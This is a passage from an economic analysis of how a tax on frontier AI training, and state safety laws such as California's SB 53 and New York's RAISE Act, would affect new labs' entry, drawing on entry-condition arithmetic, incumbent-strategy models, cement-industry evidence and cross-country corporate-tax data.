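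With or without the tax, a lab with a 4% chance stays out and a lab with an 8% chance enters. The tax changes the decision only for labs with a chance between 5% and 5.5%, so its effect depends on how many would-be entrants are in that range. The table compares two imaginary groups of labs.

| Tax | Break-even chance | Entrants lost if chances range evenly from 0% to 20% | Entrants lost if chances range evenly from 4% to 6% |
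|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 3% | 50% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 17% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 33% | 100% |

The same 10% tax removes one in thirty entrants from the first group and half from the second. A list of successful labs can't show which group is more realistic, because it leaves out labs that never found backers and doesn't record how close investors came to turning down the labs they funded.

Nobody can estimate a lab's chances of success to within half a percentage point. One investor might put them at 2% and another at 15%. The tax will still lead a few more investors to refuse, because each has to decide whether the odds are good enough, and the tax raises the break-even point.

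Valuations show roughly how far the best-known labs are from that point. In April 2025 investors put $2 billion into Safe Superintelligence at a valuation of $32 billion. If the valuation included the new money, they received 6.25% of the company. If a 10% tax had forced the lab to raise $2.2 billion for the same work, the investors would have wanted about 6.9%, so the founders could have covered the tax by selling another 0.6% of the company.

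Headline valuations overstate this cushion because new investors usually get their money back first and because the lab would also owe tax on its later spending. A group that investors value at barely more than the money it needs has no cushion.

### What the simple condition leaves out

Some labs are worth backing but can't raise more money. Under a 10% tax, a lab with $1.2 billion to spend on training could buy $1.09 billion of computing, or 9% less. At the recent growth rate of training costs, that would put the lab about a month further behind. A 100% tax would halve its computing and put it more than six months further behind, which would be enough to keep any lab from reaching the frontier if the leaders carried on as before.

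But the leaders would pay the tax too. If it made every lab cut its computing by the same proportion, the newcomer would be no further behind than before. If every lab raised prices to cover the tax, success would be worth more. With V at $210 billion instead of $200 billion, the break-even chance under a 10% tax would be 5.2% instead of 5.5%. However, a successful lab has to keep training models and paying the tax on them. If those later payments reduced V to $190 billion, the break-even chance would be 5.8%.

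The condition also assumes that the lab loses the whole $10 billion if it fails. If it could instead recover $6 billion by selling its chips, it would need a 2.1% chance of success to break even, and a 10% tax would raise this to 2.6%. The increase is still about half a percentage point, but it raises the required chance by a quarter instead of a tenth.

Suppliers may bear part of the tax. If a tax reduces demand for computing, sellers may have to lower their prices. The share that buyers pay is roughly

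s ÷ (s + d),

where s is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises 1%, and d is the percentage by which demand falls. While chips are scarce, supply can hardly grow. If s is 0.2 and d is 1, buyers pay only a sixth of the tax, and a 10% tax raises the break-even chance to just 5.1%. Once chipmakers can expand, s might be 3, and buyers would pay three-quarters.

Suppliers would absorb much less of a tax that covered only frontier training, because frontier labs use a minority of the world's AI chips. A cloud company wouldn't need to give a taxed lab a discount if an untaxed customer would pay the full price. Nvidia might still help a lab it wanted as a customer by investing more in it.

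A change in computing costs can also affect companies that never buy chips. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells to two competing application companies. When computing gets cheaper, the developer earns more, but the application companies may earn less. A tax would push in the opposite direction, so the developer could bear part of the cost while some of its customers gained. The model doesn't include a decision to enter the market, so it can't show how many developers would remain.

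### How an incumbent might respond

The entry condition treats V as fixed, but an incumbent can reduce what a newcomer would earn. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this with three companies over two periods. An incumbent sells access to its AI model, a customer builds a product on it, and an entrant offers a rival model in the second period.

The incumbent chooses a high or low price and how much material to publish, such as model weights, documentation and software tools. Publishing more makes its model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But the customer can reuse some of that material with the entrant's model, which makes switching easier. Experience with the incumbent's model makes switching harder, because the customer has learned how to get good results from it and would lose that advantage.

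In the main version of the model, the entrant always enters the market. An appendix adds a fixed cost of entry, and the incumbent's best strategy then depends on its size. The numbers below come from the paper's illustrative values and are not in any real currency.

| Cost of entry | Incumbent's best strategy | Does the entrant come in? |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.8 | keep the customer with a low price, or let it switch | only if the incumbent lets the customer switch |
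| 2.8 to 7.0 | publish little enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high price | no |
| 7.0 or more | publish everything and charge the high price | no |

Xu and colleagues don't include a tax, but a tax that raises the cost of entry can move the entrant from one row to the next. If entry costs 2.7 and experience matters little, the incumbent lets the customer switch, and the entrant earns 7.0 and makes a large profit. Even if the incumbent published nothing, the entrant would earn 2.8, enough to cover its costs.

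A 10% tax raises the cost of entry to 2.97, which lets the incumbent make entry unprofitable by publishing almost nothing. The entrant stays out, and the customer pays 2.5 per unit in the second period instead of 0.5.

The simple condition would not predict this, because the entrant expected to earn more than twice its taxed cost and so was far from marginal. The tax stopped the entrant only by making the incumbent's secrecy effective. If entry had cost 2.0, the same tax would have had no effect.

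Real incumbents have less control than the one in the model. In the model, a single incumbent can commit to its second-period price, and the two AI models are about equally capable. In reality, newcomers also learn from each other. Anthropic can hide its methods and block distillation, but it can't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing their own methods. A tax would be more likely to have this effect if those companies also stopped publishing.

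### What happened in the cement industry

There has never been a tax on frontier training, so the evidence has to come from other industries. Cement is a helpful comparison because a large new plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars and each regional market has only a few producers. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied the cement industry after the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. The amendments required existing plants to get operating permits, and new plants also had to pass extra environmental tests before opening.

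Ryan couldn't observe the cost of entry directly, so he used a mathematical model of when firms enter, expand and leave to estimate which costs best explain what American cement firms did in the 1980s and 1990s.

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sunk cost of entry | $183 million | $223 million |
| Chance that a potential entrant's cost is below $50 million | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| Entries | 15 | 4 |
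| Exits | 51 | 6 |

The average cost of entry rose by 22%, while the number of entries fell by nearly three-quarters. The second row helps to explain why entries fell so much more than costs rose. Most potential entrants had costs too high to enter even before 1990, so new plants came mainly from the few with unusually low costs. The 22% rise in the average more than halved the number of potential entrants with costs below $50 million.

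Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with two established firms and two potential entrants. With the higher entry costs, the market had four firms 40% less often, and prices were about 2% higher. The larger established firm's profits rose by $33 million, or 6%. Compliance cost each existing plant an estimated $5 million to $10 million, so a large established firm could gain more than it spent on compliance. In a market that started with no firms, producers' total profits fell because every producer paid the higher entry cost.

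The size of the estimated increase calls for caution. Ryan estimates that the average cost of entry rose by about $40 million, but industry sources put the cost of the extra tests at only $5 million to $10 million per new plant. Delays and legal risk may account for some of the difference. The estimate may also include the effects of other changes that made cement less attractive in the 1990s, because the study compares two periods and has no group of unaffected plants.

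The extra tests applied only to new plants, whereas an AI training tax would also apply to incumbents' new models. A closer comparison is a carbon tax, which Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) simulated for the same industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*. In the simulation, every American producer paid the tax, yet some left the market and others cut capacity, which made the market more concentrated. At $21 a ton, the loss to society was small when capacity was held fixed, but exceeded $1 billion when firms could close or shrink plants.

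The carbon study also found that taxing cement firms for the full harm from their emissions usually left society worse off. Firms with few competitors already produce less than is best for society, and the tax made them produce even less. The same problem may not apply to frontier AI if competition makes labs train risky models too quickly, as it does in Gan's model of an AI race.

### Corporate taxes and new businesses

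In *The Effect of Corporate Taxes on Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2010), Djankov, Ganser and colleagues compared taxes in 85 countries. They asked accountants in each country to calculate the tax bill of the same imaginary company, which had 60 employees and made ceramic flower pots. This made the tax rates comparable even where countries had different deductions. The rate for the company's first year ranged from zero in Hong Kong and Mongolia to nearly 40% in Bolivia.

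For 62 of the countries, Djankov and colleagues could also measure entry, the number of newly registered limited companies each year as a share of existing ones. The average was about 8%. Where the tax rate was 10 percentage points higher, the entry rate was 1.4 points lower, a difference of about a sixth of the average.

Countries with high taxes may also have other policies that discourage new businesses. Djankov and colleagues controlled for several, including inflation, business regulation and the security of property rights, and still found a large effect. But their tax data cover only 2004, so they couldn't compare a country before and after a tax change. Some businesses may also have operated without registering, which a frontier lab could hardly do.

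They studied a tax on profits. Failed companies don't pay it, but it affects the entry condition in a similar way to a tax on costs. In the example with a $10 billion cost and a $200 billion prize, a 10% tax on a successful lab's profit would leave its owners with $181 billion. The break-even chance of success would rise to 5.5%, the same as with a 10% tax on costs.

### What carries over to frontier AI

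If frontier labs responded as strongly as the companies in the 62 countries, a 10% tax would have stopped about two of the eleven attempts since 2023. If they responded like cement firms, in proportion to the rise in costs, it would have stopped three or four. These are rough estimates, and there are good reasons to expect a different number.

Frontier AI, like cement, has few firms and large sunk costs. Many groups would probably like to enter but can't raise the money. If so, small cost increases could affect entry more than the list of funded labs suggests. The finding that incumbents can gain from a rule they also have to obey probably applies to AI too, since the gain depends on how many competitors the rule keeps out.

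The size of the cement effect is less likely to carry over to AI. Ryan simulated a market with constant demand for cement, and expected growing demand to make firms compete harder to enter. Demand for AI is growing very quickly. A cement plant also earns a fairly predictable income, so an extra $40 million can decide whether it is worth building. Investors in a new AI lab are betting on a very large but unlikely payoff, and many would accept a slightly higher cost.

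Averages are also a poor guide with so few labs, because one decision by Nvidia or by a founder as rich as Elon Musk can change the number of entrants more than a 10% tax would. Chip controls are a bigger obstacle than a tax, and Moonshot still came within two months of the frontier despite them.

An American training tax might move the next entrant abroad instead of stopping it, unless the tax also covered foreign models sold in the United States. Cement is expensive to transport, so most American plants serve nearby customers, but a lab can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Two of the three entrants that reached the frontier are Chinese and would not pay a tax on training in the United States.

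### How California and New York treat small developers

Lawmakers can also try to protect entrants by exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do for safety rules. SB 53 followed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
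|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| "Frontier developer" | has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | same |
| "Large frontier developer" | also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates | same |
| Duty of every frontier developer | publish a transparency report on each new model | same |
| Further duties of large developers | publish a safety framework and summarise catastrophic risks | same, and pay a share of oversight costs |

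According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The current test is based on revenue, which helps labs that spend heavily before they have customers. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have counted as large under the old test, but it doesn't under the current one because it has no revenue.

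New York also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold still have to publish transparency reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists what these must contain, such as contact details, the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Any lab that can afford a frontier training run can afford to prepare these reports.

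For now, the computing threshold does more than the revenue test to exempt entrants. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, is well above the threshold, while Mistral's Large 4, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Thinking Machines' Inkling are far below it. Mistral expects enough revenue in 2026 to meet the $500 million test, but it won't count as a frontier developer until it trains a much larger model.

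As computing gets cheaper, more newcomers will cross the computing threshold, and the revenue test will matter more. Renting enough H100s for 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same amount of computing will cost about $42 million three years later.

A newcomer that builds on someone else's model could cross the compute threshold sooner, because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* counts the original training run as well as any later training. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host another developer's model or build applications on it are not frontier developers.

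### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Critics of both California bills argued that the legislation would help the largest companies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt universities, the public sector and small technology companies, which were already at a disadvantage. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. In October 2025, after SB 53 had become law, the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, at the expense of start-ups.

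The economic argument behind these complaints is that safety rules often impose fixed costs. A large company can pay a team of lawyers and safety staff out of its existing revenue, while a newcomer has to use investors' money. A large company can also help write rules that it already follows. Ryan's cement study supports part of this argument, since the largest incumbents could gain even after paying their compliance costs.

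Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, replied that SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. In reply to Sacks, Dario Amodei said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups. He was right about the main duties but did not mention that the exemption doesn't cover transparency reports.

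The companies' positions don't show a simple pattern of incumbents protecting themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it even though it would have covered his newcomer, xAI. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors and no AI company. The law also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers that could make entry slightly easier.

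Complying with these rules probably costs too little to stop a well-funded lab. A $10 million compliance cost would raise the break-even chance in the $10 billion example from 5% to 5.005%. The same amount would be a serious expense for a company training a $15 million model, but models that small are below the computing threshold.

Li also objected that newcomers often build on open-weight models from larger developers, so a rule that makes those developers afraid to publish their models raises newcomers' costs. Exempting small companies from the rule doesn't prevent this. Wiener had changed SB 1047 to reduce the risk, so that developers would not need to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. A training tax could have the same indirect effect, because a developer that gives its models away has less revenue to pay the tax.

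A revenue exemption would also work less well for a corrective tax than for a reporting rule, because a lab without sales would pay nothing. A tax-free allowance for computing would avoid this. With an allowance of $140 million per developer, a 10% tax would cost $6 million on a $200 million run and $136 million on a $1.5 billion run. The smaller lab would pay 3% of its costs and the larger one 9%, but both would still pay 10% on each additional dollar of computing.
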